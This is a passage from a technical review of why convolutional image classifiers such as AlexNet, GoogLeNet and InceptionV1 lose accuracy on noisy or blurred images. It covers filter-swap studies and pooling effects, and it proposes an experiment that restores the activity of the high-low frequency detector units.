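| Corrupted images, standard | 35% | 58% | 57% |
| Corrupted images, adversarially trained | 45% | 39% | 49% |

In AlexNet, the smoother first-layer filters blocked noise that the standard filters let through. Adding noise hardly changed the roughness of the smoother filters' output. But GoogLeNet's filters also became smoother, and its accuracy on corrupted images fell by about 20 points, so blocking fine noise early in the network isn't enough to handle corruptions in general.

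Chen and colleagues also silenced units one at a time and counted how many answers changed on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Units that an automatic method had labelled as texture detectors also mattered for recognising shapes. A high-low frequency detector could likewise contribute to much more than the boundary units it feeds most strongly. However, the test images had no added noise.

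### Swapping clean activity into a noisy network

The closest design to a real test comes from Borkar and Karam (2017), in *DeepCorrect*. They showed AlexNet and ResNet18 images with Gaussian noise or blur, which lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 57% to about 24% and 23%. Then, for one filter at a time, they replaced its output with the output it had produced for the undistorted image. The filter's correction priority is the accuracy regained:

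τ = p_swap − p_distorted

In AlexNet, correcting the highest-ranked half of the filters in any one layer recovered much of the lost accuracy. Most of the highest-ranked first-layer filters for blur respond to stripes of a certain frequency and orientation. The highest-ranked filters for noise also included some that respond to blobs of colour.

*Improving Image Classification Robustness through Selective CNN-Filters Fine-Tuning* (2019) found less difference between the two distortions. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, it compared the quarter of first-layer filters most sensitive to noise with the quarter most sensitive to blur. The two groups shared 6 of 8 filters in one network and 19 of 24 in the other, compared with 2 and 6 expected by chance. Some filters may be sensitive to distortion in general, whether it adds or removes high frequencies.

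Borkar and Karam calculated priorities for every filter in AlexNet, including those in the second layer, where Entezari and Bair found their blur-contrast boundary units. Nobody seems to have checked whether those units rank highly. This would be fairly easy, but separately trained copies of AlexNet number their units differently, so someone would have to identify the boundary units again.

A high rank still wouldn't prove that a unit causes the failure. Swapping in a unit's clean activity gives later layers information about the undistorted image, so a unit can rank high because its clean output is very informative, even if noise disturbs it no more than any other unit.

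Some explanations for noise sensitivity don't involve particular units. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 trained models with Gaussian noise. Performance fell less relative to other models when a model had larger filters or patches in its first layer and took smaller images as input. Averaging over a larger area cancels more of the noise. Under the paper's assumptions, doubling the width of a first-layer filter cuts the noise energy that passes through it to about a quarter.

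Kim and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 with average pooling instead of max pooling, which raised accuracy on noisy images from 27% to 43% for aircraft but only from 26% to 27% for birds. Max pooling does worse partly because noise raises the largest value in each neighbourhood. The largest of nine independent Gaussian values is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

This could also affect the detectors, since InceptionV1 has a max-pooling step just before mixed3a. Noise on the smooth side of a boundary would look like fine texture after pooling. But the same step feeds every other unit in the layer, so if changing the pooling improved accuracy, that would not show whether the detectors were involved.

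### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these studies silenced or restored the high-low frequency detectors while a network classified noisy or blurred images, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Such an experiment would be quite feasible in InceptionV1, where researchers have already identified the fifteen units.

The main test would adapt Borkar and Karam's swap. For each distorted photograph, one would replace the fifteen detectors' activity with their activity for the clean version, leave the rest of mixed3a alone and let the network finish. The share of the damage that this repairs is

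R = (A_restored − A_distorted) / (A_clean − A_distorted)

where A is accuracy. If accuracy is 70% on clean images, 40% on noisy ones and 43% after the swap, R is 10%.

That figure means little without a control. A suitable control would be to repeat the swap with many random sets of fifteen units from the same layer, matched to the detectors for how active they usually are and how much the noise changes them. If the matched sets raise accuracy to 42% on average, only one of the three percentage points gained is specific to the detectors.

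The reverse swap would put the detectors' noisy activity into a network processing a clean image. If accuracy barely fell, unreliable detectors alone couldn't explain much of the failure. Silencing the units is less informative, because they may help equally on clean and noisy images. If silencing them lowered accuracy from 70% to 68% on clean images and from 40% to 38% on noisy ones, the detectors would be useful, but noise would lower accuracy by 30 points with or without them.

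One could test whether the detectors help through the boundary units in mixed3b by restoring the detectors while holding those units at their noisy values. If most of the benefit disappeared, the detectors would be helping mainly through those units. If it remained, they would be helping some other way, perhaps through the curve and texture units they also feed.

Finally, one could repeat the main swap with single waves and plot R at each frequency. If the linking argument is right, R should be highest at the frequencies that most disturb the detectors, and higher there than for the controls. If R were no higher for the detectors than for other units at any frequency, the detectors would be no more responsible for the classifier's sensitivity than the rest of the layer. An adversarially trained GoogLeNet would be a useful second case, since it has the same architecture but should differ in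 its sensitivity to noise.
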